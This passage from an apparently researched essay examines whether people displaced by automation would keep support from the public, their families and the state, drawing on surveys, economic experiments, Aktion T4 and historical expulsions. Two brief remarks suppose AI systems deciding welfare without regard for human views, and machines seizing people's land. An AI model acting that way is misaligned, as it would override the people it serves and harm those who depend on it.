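Van Oorschot also compared surveys from across Europe that asked people how concerned they were about the living conditions of different groups. People were most concerned about the old, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and then immigrants. The order was much the same in countries with very different welfare systems.

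The criteria explain this fairly well. Nobody can avoid growing old, most old people have worked or raised children, and nearly everyone has old relatives. Unemployed people do worse on control because others suspect they could find a job if they tried. Immigrants do worse on identity, and many people doubt that immigrants have paid in.

Survey respondents can express concern without paying anything, so the ranking shows whom they would rather help but is weak evidence of how much they would pay. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether such preferences have protected pensions better than unemployment benefits.

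### Lazy or unlucky

Michael Bang Petersen, a Danish political scientist, argued in 2012 that people judge welfare policy with instincts that evolved for helping others in small groups. Someone who shares food with a neighbour needs to know whether the neighbour is unlucky or taking advantage. Petersen found that people in different countries spontaneously sorted welfare recipients into the lazy and the unlucky, whatever their politics.

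Lene Aarøe and Petersen tested the idea in 2014 on representative samples of Americans and Danes. When respondents read only that a man was on welfare, the Danes were more willing to support him than the Americans were. Other respondents read two more sentences about him. In one version, he had always had a regular job until he was injured at work, and he was keen to return. In another, he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and didn't want one. With either version, the difference between the two countries almost disappeared.

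So Danes seem to support welfare more than Americans do largely because they picture a different recipient, and reading two sentences about a recipient is enough to change that picture. A hostile public could become sympathetic to people without work if it learned that they were unlucky. But decades of living in a generous welfare state had not made the Danes generous towards a man who seemed lazy. If people who still earned came to see everyone else as idle, a long tradition of support might not protect them much. An experiment that takes a few seconds of reading can't show how long such a change of mind lasts, and in real life people hear competing stories.

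The second version is especially relevant to automation because it describes a man who has never had a regular job. But it also describes him as healthy and unwilling to work, so the experiment can't show how much his lack of a work history counted against him. A young person who had applied for 300 jobs and got none would also have no work history, but would be willing to work.

### Luck and other people's money

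Economists have studied the same distinction with real payments. In an experiment that Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden published in 2020, Americans and Norwegians acted as "spectators". Each spectator learned that two workers had done a task online and that one was due to get all the money. They could leave this as it was or transfer some of the money to the other worker.

In some cases a lottery had decided who would be paid, and in others the more productive worker had won. Spectators in both the United States and Norway accepted far more inequality when it reflected productivity. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians overall, because their views of what was fair differed. Losing some of the money in each transfer affected people's choices much less than the source of the inequality did.

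In a fully automated economy, hardly anyone's income would reflect their own work. The owner of a thousand robots might have founded a company, bought shares at the right time or inherited them. Many people would see at least the last two as luck, and these results suggest that they would favour sharing the proceeds. People who believe that owners deserve whatever their property earns, presumably including many owners, would disagree.

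Spectators also have an advantage over taxpayers, because none of the money is theirs. If most voters are poor and still decide on taxes, they may behave like spectators who gain when recipients get more. If owners decide, they will be choosing how much of their own money to give up, as the students did in the Dutch experiments, but with far more than 20 guilders at stake.

### When a machine takes the job

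By van Oorschot's criteria, people who lose their jobs to machines should seem more deserving than other unemployed people. They didn't choose to be replaced, and most had been working until then. But this sympathy may not turn into support for higher benefits.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments, with results first circulated in 2019, in which she told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare policy. The respondents read about a general threat, at a time when few of them had seen software do their work. They might have responded differently to reading about a particular person who had lost her job to a machine, or to losing their own.

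*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. About 37% of the workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The figure was 40% among white-collar workers and 29% among manual and service workers.

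Jacobs divided workers by what they valued most in a job: pay, the work itself, the company of others, or status. In Britain, where the survey also asked about redistribution, workers who most valued company or status supported it slightly more if they thought AI was likely to take their own job. This link was almost absent among people who worked mainly for the money, who were already further to the left. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs throughout their industry, support for redistribution was higher for those who valued pay or the work itself.

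These mixed results don't show that fear of AI changes what people want from the state. Pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and distrust the rich. Jacobs also discusses earlier research in which workers exposed to automation moved towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't favour wider welfare. Transfers to these workers didn't seem to prevent this shift. One explanation is that they wanted to regain their social standing and saw money as a poor substitute. If that happened on a large scale, the people who most needed a coalition for generous support might use their votes for something else.

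### Would people accept being paid not to work?

Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary they would want as a guaranteed income to give up their job. A slight majority would leave for 80%, and about three-quarters for their full salary. One in five would refuse even 120%. In India 29% refused, but most respondents there were urban graduates, so they may not be typical of the country.

The more people expected AI to replace them, the less income they asked for, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Pessimists may simply be more likely both to expect replacement and to ask for less. But if the threat itself lowers what people ask for, a population afraid of losing its jobs might agree to a smaller income than it would have demanded earlier, and then be stuck with it.

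The willingness to quit could also make people seem less deserving. Someone who still had a job and paid for the others might point out that most of them would have stopped working anyway, and conclude that they were lazy recipients. Judgements about who deserves support are often unfair, and this one would be too, because the offer these people accepted is much like a pension.

Survey answers about how people would use their time make a stronger case for supporting them. Among those who valued the work itself, 57% said they would volunteer or look after someone if they lost their jobs and received a basic income. So did 46% of those who worked mainly for the money, although 79% of that group also wanted more rest, hobbies or travel. People tend to overstate their good intentions in surveys, but a society that recognised unpaid care as a contribution would have much less reason to think of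 people without jobs as idle.

### What would people who never worked be owed?

People rank the old as most deserving of support partly because they see them as having paid in. Judged only by contribution, a 25-year-old woman who has never found a job has no claim to support, because she has paid in nothing and, if machines do all the work, nobody expects her to pay in later.

But people disabled from birth may never have earned a wage either, and the public considers sick and disabled people much more deserving of support than the unemployed. It seems that a person doesn't need to have contributed if she clearly needs help and clearly couldn't have avoided needing it. In a fully automated economy the 25-year-old would meet the second condition as well as anyone, because there would be no job for her to get, however hard she tried.

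Her position is worse while some jobs remain. If a third of adults still work, they can tell themselves that she could have had a job too if she had tried harder, and she needs their taxes or votes. Public sympathy might therefore be weakest partway through automation and recover once nobody could reasonably be blamed for not working. A programme would have to survive until then to benefit from the recovery.

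Need has a different drawback. As the economy grows, food, a home and medicine become easier to provide, and once she has them few people would call her needy. People might defend that minimum for a very long time and still see no reason why her income should rise with the price of land. So sympathy could protect her from destitution without protecting her share of anything scarce.

Claims to support based on past work also disappear when the people who hold them die. Suppose employers stopped hiring in 2040, and the youngest people with any work experience were then 20. By 2070, nobody under 50 would ever have had a job. By 2100, anyone who had paid in would be at least 80. Benefits that began as a reward for work would by then go almost entirely to people who had never worked, so defenders of the benefits would need another argument.

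These studies tested only humans, most of whom had grown up expecting to work. We don't know how people would judge each other after two generations without jobs. If AI systems decided who got support, human ideas of deservingness would matter only as far as the systems shared them or had to obey people who held them.

The 25-year-old could reply that her parents and grandparents built the economy that the machines took over, and that she has inherited their claim. People readily accept this argument when the inheritance is property. An heir who lives on her grandfather's shares gets her dividends whether or not she is hard-working, grateful or poor, and whatever her neighbours think of her. Someone who depends on a benefit has to keep other people convinced that she deserves it, possibly for 60 years.

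## Studies of family support under economic strain

Relatives usually need less convincing than strangers that someone deserves support. Parents feed a severely disabled son without asking what he has contributed, and many adults look after a father who no longer recognises them. Whether families could protect people without work depends partly on why relatives help, because each motive can fail for a different reason.

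### Affection, exchange and custom

Some relatives help out of affection, because they care how the dependant is doing. Others help in exchange for something, such as childcare, a share of a pension or an inheritance. Still others follow the social norm that children look after their parents, and their neighbours would think badly of a son who didn't. Expecting to grow old oneself can strengthen any of these motives.

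Suppose a grandmother's income rises by 100 a month. A son who acts only from affection will probably send her less, because she needs less. A son who hopes to inherit may visit more often, because she now has more to leave. A son who follows custom will keep doing what other sons do.

Economists have used this kind of reasoning to test the motives for family support. If parents care about a grown child's comfort as they do about their own, and already give her money, they should hand back the whole dollar when a dollar of income is moved from her to them. *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, a 1997 study of American families, found that parents handed back less than 13 cents. The test rejects only a very strict kind of altruism, since loving parents may not know exactly what their daughter earns, or may want her to manage on her own. But it suggests that family gifts respond much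 less to need than pure affection would imply.

### Visits and inheritances

Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, asked whether parents use inheritances to buy attention. In their model, a parent keeps wealth in forms she can leave to her heirs and divides it according to how they treat her. This works only if she can credibly threaten to leave the money to someone else. A mother of three can do this by favouring the daughter who visits, but a mother of one probably can't make the threat credible, because her child knows there is no other heir she would prefer.

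The model therefore predicts that wealthier parents will get more visits if they have several children, but not if they have only one. Bernheim and colleagues tested this on a survey of retired Americans that recorded how often their children visited and telephoned. Parents with more wealth to leave heard from their children more often if they had at least two, but wealth made no clear difference for parents of only children. They concluded that bequests often serve as payment for services.

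Later work weakened this conclusion. In 1998 the economist Maria Perozek repeated the analysis with a different survey that had more information about the children and their families, and found that the link between wealth and attention wasn't robust. Most American parents also divide their estates equally, which is surprising if they use their wills to reward good behavior. They might do so because the threat of leaving a child less worked and never had to be carried out, but that explanation makes the theory hard to refute.

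If exchange does matter in family support, people who live on a state income have little to offer. Their payments stop when they die, so they have nothing to leave their children. They could still offer their time. A grandmother who looks after toddlers all week gives her children a good reason to keep her close, at least until the toddlers grow up or a machine can look after them more cheaply.

### The old and the frail

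Around 1980 the anthropologists Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman compared how about 60 non-industrial societies treated old people, by coding ethnographers' accounts of each one. About 40 of the accounts had usable information. In roughly half of these, people hastened some old people's deaths by killing them, abandoning them or withholding food and care. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) summarises three surveys of this kind and puts the share more cautiously, at over a third. Close relatives usually made the decision, which often depended mainly on how much food was available.

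Many of the same societies treated old people with respect. Glascock and Feinman explained this by separating the "intact" old, who could still look after themselves, from the "decrepit", who could not. A community might honour a man of 65 for his knowledge and leave him behind at 75, when he could no longer walk. According to *Status of Older People*, an encyclopedia article that draws on their work, tribal societies most often consider people old when their social or economic role changes.

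These figures count customs, not deaths, and an ethnographer may have recorded a practice that people resorted to once in a generation or only talked about. Even so, the pattern gives reason to doubt that respect for elders shows that a society protects people who produce nothing. The respected elders often owned property, settled disputes or knew where to find water in a drought. The frail were the ones who produced nothing, and they were often only tolerated.

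A healthy 30-year-old who has lost her job to a machine can still cook, nurse a sick uncle and look after herself. Her relatives would find her much easier to support than someone who needs to be lifted out of bed.

### Bad harvests and the killing of "witches"

Miguel's own study shows what can happen to dependants when a family's income suddenly falls. It covers Meatu, a poor rural district of western Tanzania where people sometimes kill neighbours or relatives they accuse of witchcraft. Of the victims for whom he had details, 96% were women, and their average age was about 58. Nearly all had relatives in the village, 87% lived with other people, and the killers were typically relatives.

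Miguel used the weather to test whether poverty leads to violence, because villagers can't influence it. A simple comparison of rich and poor villages would prove little, since poverty and violence can have a common cause, such as bad local government. His team asked village councils about droughts, floods, epidemics and murders in each year from 1992 to 2002, and got usable answers from 67 villages. Drought or flooding lowered average income by about a quarter.

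Villages had about twice as many witch murders in years of extreme rainfall as in other years, an increase of 0.085 per village. Other murders didn't rise, so a general breakdown of order can't explain the result. Witch murders also didn't rise during epidemics, which bring death and fear but didn't reduce incomes in Meatu. If families had simply wanted someone to blame for their suffering, epidemics should have led to more killings too.

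The data included only 65 witch murders, and when Miguel allowed for differences between years that affected the whole district, the estimated increase fell to 0.056 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). He also relied on officials' memories of the weather, although their reports matched the district's one rainfall station fairly well.

A serious loss of income was apparently enough to lead families to kill, even when no one seemed likely to starve. Maize was cheap enough for even the poorest households to buy, and nearly half of the killings took place between May and July, when the new harvest was starting to come in. Poverty was not the only factor. The Sukuma regions of western Tanzania had 12% of the country's population but two-thirds of its reported witch killings, and within Meatu the killings in bad years were concentrated in villages where more people followed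 traditional religions. Miguel suggests that believing a relative is a witch lets people justify killing her to themselves and others.

The killers were also rarely punished. Police arrested 1,622 people over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s, and courts convicted seven. Old men were safer than old women partly because they sat on the village councils, which gave their households access to power. A woman usually moved to her husband's village when she married, so she grew old far from her brothers, cousins and childhood friends.

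Each year, about one in 500 women over 50 was killed or attacked as a witch. At that rate, the risk over 30 years is almost 6%.

Miguel proposes paying old women a regular pension, which would turn them from a cost to the household into a source of income. Witch killings fell sharply in South Africa's Northern Province after old people there began to receive pensions in the early 1990s, but so much else changed in the country in those years that the pensions may not be the cause. Such a pension protects a woman by making her useful to her relatives again. If the state stopped paying it, she would lose that usefulness along with her income.

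### What pensions replaced

In 1880, 46% of retired American men lived in a household headed by one of their children or another relative. The figure fell to 22% by 1940 and 5% by 1990. The economist Dora Costa showed that more than half of this decline came before 1940, when Social Security, the American state pension, had barely started to pay, though people often blame the decline on Social Security or on selfish children.

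In *Displacing the Family*, Costa (1997) studied the federal government's pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War. The pensions were worth about 30% of a factory worker's income in 1910. In her 1998 book chapter of the same name, she reports that 20% of the retired veterans in her main sample lived in a relative's household, compared with 32% of retired men who hadn't served.

Veterans might have been healthier or richer than other men, so Costa also compared 361 retired veterans with each other, allowing for their age, health, former occupation and number of children. A 10% larger pension made a man about 8% less likely to live as a dependant in a relative's home. From this she calculated that rising incomes could explain up to 86% of the decline between 1910 and 1940. In *The Rise of Retirement Among African Americans* (2008), she found that Black veterans, who were much poorer, responded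 far more strongly to their pensions than white veterans did.

Many old people had apparently lived with their children because they couldn't afford not to, and they chose homes of their own once they had the money. This doesn't mean that their children stopped caring about them, since a daughter who lives nearby can still bring meals. In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, a higher pension tax also didn't reduce players' support for their parents.

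Old people with no family to turn to fared worse, according to Costa's chapter. In Massachusetts in 1910, 64% of the people in almshouses had no living children, and only 8% had children or other close relatives whom officials thought able to help. Support was also weaker when the children themselves were poor. Around 1900, professionals and business owners were much more likely than labourers to have a parent living with them, probably because labourers had neither the space nor the money.

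### How quickly customs change

Customs can change within a generation once they stop serving their purpose. Bau (2021), in *Can Policy Change Culture?*, studied ethnic groups in which custom decides whether daughters ("matrilocal" groups) or sons ("patrilocal" groups) stay at home after marriage and support their parents. These customs have lasted for centuries and give parents a reason to invest in the child who will stay. In Indonesia, girls from matrilocal groups got up to about 0.4 more years of schooling, relative to their brothers, than other girls did.

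Indonesia introduced a large pension scheme in 1977. In *How pension plans changed kinship traditions*, Bau compared women from matrilocal groups with other women, women young enough to grow up under the scheme with women who were too old, and provinces where the scheme was strong with provinces where it was weak. Employers often evaded the scheme at first, so she measured its strength by the number of local pension offices. A general trend in Indonesian family life could explain her result only if it happened to affect the same women, in the same provinces, at the same time.

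The women who were more exposed to the scheme as girls got less education and were less likely to live with their parents after marriage. Bau estimates that the scheme reduced matrilocal living among these women by seven percentage points. Before it began, they were at least 13 points more likely than other women to live with their parents after marriage, so the scheme removed roughly half of the difference. She found the same pattern among sons in patrilocal groups in Ghana, which introduced a pension scheme in 1972. A VoxChina article reports that a rural pension scheme in China had a lasting effect, with old people relying less on relatives and more on money from the state.

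The Indonesian effects were disproportionately large in the third of provinces where the scheme was strongest. Bau explains this by arguing that people's willingness to follow a custom depends on how many others follow it. A daughter who moves away when all her friends have stayed home brings shame on herself, but nobody notices if half of them have left. The change can therefore spread to families without a pension.

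In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How policy shapes culture* (2021), Bau pointed out that pensions serve exactly the purpose these customs used to serve, so the customs were likely to change quickly. Other customs might change more slowly. *Culture, Policy, and Economic Development* (Bau, Lowes and Montero, 2025) reviews evidence that a policy's effects also depend on the local culture, so the same pension could change families less elsewhere.

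None of these studies shows what happens if the state later stops paying. Parents who expected to live on a pension and raised their children to move away can't go back and raise them differently. A basic income that lasted 40 years and then collapsed might leave people with less help from relatives than if it had never existed. This makes a late cut more dangerous than an early one, but it isn't a good reason to refuse people the income.

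### Fewer relatives

Families are also getting smaller. In 2023, Diego Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues projected family trees for every country. They estimated that the average 65-year-old woman had about 41 living relatives in 1950 and will have 25 in 2095. More of those relatives will be old, because families will have fewer cousins and more great-grandparents.

So far, relatives in rich countries haven't stopped helping. AARP, an American organisation for older people, and the National Alliance for Caregiving estimated in 2025 that 63 million Americans were caring for an adult or child with a medical condition or disability, 45% more than in 2015. Some of the increase may come from people being more willing to call this work caregiving, but it would be hard to explain if family feeling had collapsed.

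Automation could make it easier for people to care for their parents, because those without jobs would have more time and machines could do the heavy physical work. Families would still need money for food, rent and medicine, though, and some people have no one to ask for help. Rachel Margolis and Ashton Verdery found in 2017 that nearly 7% of Americans over 55 had no living spouse or biological children.

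### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

Family ties are tested hardest when a state decides that dependants should die. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Officials ran the programme, later named Aktion T4 after its address, from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

The regime had told Germans for years what disabled people cost. A poster from about 1938 showed a disabled man and said that he would cost the community 60,000 Reichsmarks over his lifetime, and that this was the reader's money too. Children did textbook exercises in which they worked out how many homes for young couples the state could build with the money it spent on asylums. Racial ideology about "hereditary" illness drove the programme at least as much as cost did, but the two arguments supported each other.

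Asylums had to fill in a form for each patient, stating what work the patient did, how well they did it, and who visited them. Historians compared the files of patients who died with those of patients who survived, and found that the ability to work was one of the strongest predictors of survival. The programme killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

T4's staff sent the selected patients to six killing centres and murdered them with gas. They then sent the families false death certificates, often with an urn of ashes. Relatives soon noticed mistakes. Some families received two urns. In one common story, a man had supposedly died of appendicitis years after a surgeon removed his appendix. People who lived near the centres could see the buses arrive and the chimneys smoke.

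Some relatives protested, demanded explanations or took patients home. Protestant clergy, including the pastor Paul Gerhard Braune and Bishop Theophil Wurm, wrote to the government in 1940. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. He argued from precedent that if the state may kill people because they are unproductive, then injured workers, soldiers who come home disabled and everyone who grows old will be in danger too. People copied the sermon by hand and passed it around Germany. The regime left Galen alone, apparently for fear of losing Catholic support during the war, but it punished less prominent people who spread his words.

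Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of adult patients on 24 August 1941. By then T4 had killed 70,273 people, according to its own records.

The protests probably contributed to the halt, but historians disagree about how much. The programme had already killed roughly as many people as its planners intended, and the regime soon used many of the programme's staff to build and run death camps in occupied Poland.

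The killing of disabled people didn't end, either. The separate programme for children continued without a break. From 1942 until the end of the war, doctors and nurses in many ordinary institutions killed adults with overdoses and starvation diets, which drew far less attention than buses and gas chambers. Historians estimate that the programme killed 250,000 people across all its phases, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

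Online critics of the property argument are right that relatives protest, but the protests changed how patients were killed more than whether they were killed. When a patient was starved in a distant hospital, her death looked like any other wartime death, and her family might never learn how she died.

Not every family objected. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum for disabled children in Saxony and opposed killing them, asked the parents whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. He was shocked when 119 of the 162 who replied said yes. Some added that they didn't want to know and would rather be told that the child had died of an illness. Parents who said yes might not have actually handed over their child, and they had just lived through a war and severe hunger. Still, T4's secrecy later kept families like these from knowing, as some of the parents had wanted.

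The relatives who did object had influence partly because the state needed their sons at the front and their work in armaments factories, and because it worried about morale. Galen's remark about disabled soldiers was dangerous to the government because any soldier's mother could understand it. Relatives would have much less of this influence if machines did the fighting and the factory work.

### When the whole family loses its income

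A family works like a small insurance company. If a man loses his job when a factory closes, his wife, brother or daughter can help him until he finds another, because they probably still have jobs. This works as long as relatives have bad luck at different times.

Suppose a family has five working adults, and each has a 20% chance of losing all earning power over the next 20 years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five lose it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If a single cause would hit all five together, the chance is one in five. The relatives love each other just as much in the second case, but the family gives almost no protection against this risk. A drought in Meatu was a shared shock of this kind, and it hit families who had no insurance from outside the village.

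General automation could cost parents, children and cousins their wages within a few years of each other. Only relatives with property or a secure benefit would then have anything to share. If a decent life costs 100 a year, a woman whose shares bring in 200 could keep 100 for herself and fully support one relative. If she had 25 relatives without an income, she could give each of them 4.

Ties between rich and poor relatives could still matter politically. An owner whose brother lives on a state income has a personal reason to oppose cutting it, and he may have the money and contacts to influence the decision. But rich people tend to marry other rich people and leave their property to their own children. After three generations, the only relatives the owner's descendants have on a state income might be distant cousins they have never met.

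## Historical cases of groups that lost their protection

A historical case is a good test of a group's security only if the group's usefulness, cost or patron changed while other things stayed roughly the same. This rarely happened, because several things usually changed within a few years of each other. For example, a harvest might fail, a king might die and preachers might turn hostile, and historians still disagree about which mattered most.

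Dramatic cases can also mislead, because chroniclers recorded expulsions but hardly anyone recorded the years in which a town left its minority alone. Looking only at disasters would suggest that weak groups always lose everything eventually, and looking only at survivors, such as old sects and rich dukes, would suggest the opposite. The most useful studies count the peaceful years as well as the violent ones.

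### Jewish communities in Europe

Medieval rulers invited Jews to settle because they expected to benefit. In 1084 the bishop of Speyer wrote that bringing Jews to his town would add to its glory a thousandfold. Jews worked as merchants and later mainly as moneylenders, since the Church forbade Christians to lend at interest. Kings protected them and taxed them heavily in return, and people at the time compared Jews to sponges that soaked up the population's money until the king squeezed it out.

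Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, tested how well this protection held in hard times. They used an encyclopedia's record of 1,366 persecutions (821 expulsions and 545 pogroms) in 936 cities between 1100 and 1800. Climate scientists had reconstructed growing-season temperatures for the period from tree rings, ice cores and old documents, and the study used these in the same way that Miguel used weather in his study of Tanzania. It compared each city in colder years with the same city in warmer years, and with other cities in the same period.

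In an average five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of suffering a persecution. After five years that were a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%. Later temperatures did not predict persecutions, as one would expect if the cold was the cause. But the size of the effect is uncertain. It falls by about half without the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497. With yearly data, it is no longer statistically significant after controlling for differences between years.

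A risk of 2% every five years adds up to about 11% over 30 years and a third over a century, so most people in these communities could have lived in peace all their lives, even in a town that would later expel their grandchildren.

Royal protection of Jews failed in France in 1320. The crown had let them return in 1315 on condition that they lent money and helped to finance it. Harvests then failed year after year. Bands of peasants known as the Pastoureaux attacked royal castles in the north, then moved south and attacked Jews in towns across Languedoc. The crown tried to protect them, but massacres took place wherever its authority was weak.

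Across Europe, cold weather raised the risk about twice as much in regions with a short or broken history of stable government as it did elsewhere. Legal limits on rulers and legal protection for capital made no such difference. A minority in this period apparently needed a ruler strong enough to stop a mob, even if no law limited the ruler's power.

After about 1600, cold summers no longer led to persecution. In Germany, persecutions per year of Jewish settlement fell to less than a sixth of their earlier rate, so the departure of Jews doesn't fully explain the change. Better grain markets probably helped. Before 1600, a one-degree fall in temperature raised wheat prices by about 25%, compared with about 7% afterwards, though both estimates shrink under stricter controls. Anderson and colleagues put more weight on the growth of states that could collect taxes and keep order. Their evidence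 for this is mostly narrative, because there are no good tax records from before strong states emerged. The researchers found little sign that hatred of Jews had faded.

Strong states protected Jews from their neighbours, but Jews had no defence when such a state turned against them. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled them from Spain just after conquering Granada, and the Nazi government later used a modern bureaucracy to murder about six million Jews.

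### When others can do the same work

The Reformation made Jewish lenders less useful in Protestant German cities than in Catholic ones. After 1517, Protestant rulers came to allow, or at least tolerate, lending at interest, so Christians could openly make the kinds of loans Jews had made. The Catholic Church kept its ban. In *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2018) used this difference to study 1,298 German cities between 1300 and 1700.

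Before the Reformation, pogroms were somewhat more common in the cities that would stay Catholic. In the sixteenth century they continued to decline there but increased in Protestant cities. Overall, the likelihood of killings or expulsions of Jews in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The average for all cities was 13%. Printers in Protestant cities also published relatively more books with anti-Jewish titles.

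Competition seems to explain the increase better than Martin Luther's vicious writings about Jews do. The increase occurred only in cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation, and it was larger in cities that had specialised in trade. It was also larger under Calvinist rulers, although Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and more favourable to lending. However, Becker and Pascali have no systematic records of who was lending just after 1517, so they have to infer the competition.

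The Jews of Protestant cities were still working, however, and had become rivals of Christian lenders, who stood to gain from driving them out. A bookkeeper who has lost her job to a machine no longer competes for customers, so nobody would have this reason to attack her. She would still compete for land and energy, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect the conflict to be over those.

The hostility seems to have lasted long after its economic cause. In 1898, antisemitic parties were about 25 percentage points more likely to run a candidate in an entirely Protestant county of Prussia than in an entirely Catholic one, though Catholics also had a strong party of their own. Perhaps tolerance can also last for centuries, as this hostility seems to have done.

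### Indian Ocean ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had a great advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean because the routes followed the pilgrimage to Mecca. Hindus in India's ports couldn't copy this advantage or take it by force. Any Muslim could enter the trade, so Muslim merchants competed with each other and Hindus shared in the gains. At Somnath, in Gujarat, the authorities of a Hindu temple even let a merchant from Hormuz found a mosque on temple land.

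Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argues that peace between groups lasts only when each group offers something the other can't replicate or seize, and when they have a peaceful way to share the gains from trade. Where both conditions hold, people also develop organisations and habits that make peace easier to keep.

Europeans had broken Muslims' hold on overseas trade by the eighteenth century. Yet between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been medieval ports were still five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns. Between 1950 and 1995, they were about half as prone. The ports were poorer and more mixed than similar towns, so one would normally expect more violence there.

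To check whether Muslim traders had simply chosen places that were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that had become ports because the coastline sheltered ships from storms, and found the same peaceful legacy. Towns whose harbours later silted up also had it, so it didn't depend on continuing trade. Modern ports without a medieval past did not have it.

This is unusually good evidence that protection can outlast the usefulness that created it. But the people it protected kept working. In some towns Hindus and Muslims moved into other occupations that complemented each other, and in others they kept organisations that built trust. The legacy mattered most where politicians had little reason to protect Muslims, for instance where one party was dominant enough to win without their votes.

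The traders' main advantage was that their contacts, such as those in Hormuz, were worthless to anyone who robbed them. People who live on capital would lack this advantage, because a factory keeps running after someone takes it from its shareholders.

### Indigenous nations in North America

For two centuries, Indigenous nations in eastern North America supplied Europeans with furs and deerskins and fought beside them as allies. France and Britain competed for their support, partly with yearly presents. After Britain defeated France, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, considered the presents a waste of money and cut them. Several nations went to war in 1763 and captured eight British forts, and Britain went back to giving presents. The nations had lost France's support, but they could still threaten Britain with war if it ignored them.

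Native American nations were in a much weaker position after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped supporting its allies on American soil. By then the settlers were far more numerous, and they wanted land more than furs.

Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, distinguish between owning land and having sovereignty over it, which is the power to make and enforce laws there. A Canadian who buys a house in Ohio owns it but depends on American courts to defend her title. Indigenous nations lost both ownership and sovereignty. Carlos and colleagues consider a property right only as strong as the probability that someone will enforce it. As squatters, railways and soldiers arrived, that probability fell and treaty terms worsened. Even sparse settlement nearby sped up the loss of land.

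Settlers' own property rights became stronger over the same period, which counts against the precedent argument. Most settlers seem to have concluded that the government might take land from Indians but not from people like themselves, so their chance of being next, q in the earlier formula, stayed close to zero. The courts helped establish this distinction. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Indigenous nations had a right to occupy their land but could not sell full title to private buyers.

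The Cherokee lost their land even though they had many of the things that ought to make owners secure, including farms, a newspaper, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold on it, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. President Andrew Jackson's government didn't enforce the ruling, and Georgia distributed the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma. By a common estimate, about 4,000 died.

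Assadi doubts that removal made sense even for the United States. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indigenous nations to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up most of it without harm. In Assadi's account, Jackson abandoned this policy because of racist ideology and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other Indigenous nations then took American offers less seriously, which made the later wars worse.

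He may well be right about the cost, but the people who gained from removal did not bear it. A Georgian who won a farm in the lottery was far better off, while taxpayers elsewhere paid for later wars and soldiers from elsewhere fought them. Expropriation can therefore be a mistake for a country and still happen, because the people who press for it benefit. The same could be true of machines. If a few of them could take people's land and leave the other machines to deal with the loss of trust, that loss would do little to deter them. Even Jefferson's gentler plan would have left the Cherokee with only a fraction of their territory.

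Assadi also points out that conquerors often take less than they could. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which conquerors clearly gained by taking everything, and the colonists there found no central authority to negotiate with. This suggests that organisation protects people even when they are weak. According to the Economic Policy Institute, conditions on American reservations began to improve only when tribes took control of their own resources and decisions.

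### Owners who lived on rents

In the 1530s, England had nearly 900 monasteries, nunneries and friaries, with about 12,000 members. By some estimates they owned a quarter of the country's farmland, and many of the larger houses lived mainly on rents. They gave alms, housed travellers and prayed for the dead. But Henry VIII was short of money, and his break with the pope had cut them off from their most powerful patron.

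The Crown had taken church property before 1536. It seized the English priories of French abbeys in 1414, and Cardinal Wolsey closed about thirty small religious houses in the 1520s to pay for colleges. Each seizure could pass for a special case. In 1536 Parliament closed the houses with incomes below £200 a year, in an act that praised religious life in the larger ones. Rebels in the north demanded that Henry VIII restore the closed houses. He made promises, waited for the rebels to go home and executed their leaders. By 1540 the larger houses had been closed too. Most of the monks got a modest pension for life.

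The Crown sold much of the monks' land to gentry and merchants. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament accepted the pope's authority only after these buyers had made sure they could keep the land. A whole class of owners had lost everything, but this didn't make the buyers' own property less secure, because unlike the monks, they sat in Parliament and the monarch needed their cooperation.

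The French nobility lost its privileges in 1789. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that nobles had once governed and protected their villages, but that royal officials had taken over this work. The nobles still collected dues from the peasants and escaped many taxes. Tocqueville thought peasants came to hate the dues, which their ancestors had tolerated, because they no longer got anything in return. The revolutionaries abolished the dues and confiscated the estates of nobles who fled the country. Most nobles stayed, however, and historians have estimated that the nobility lost only about a fifth of its land.

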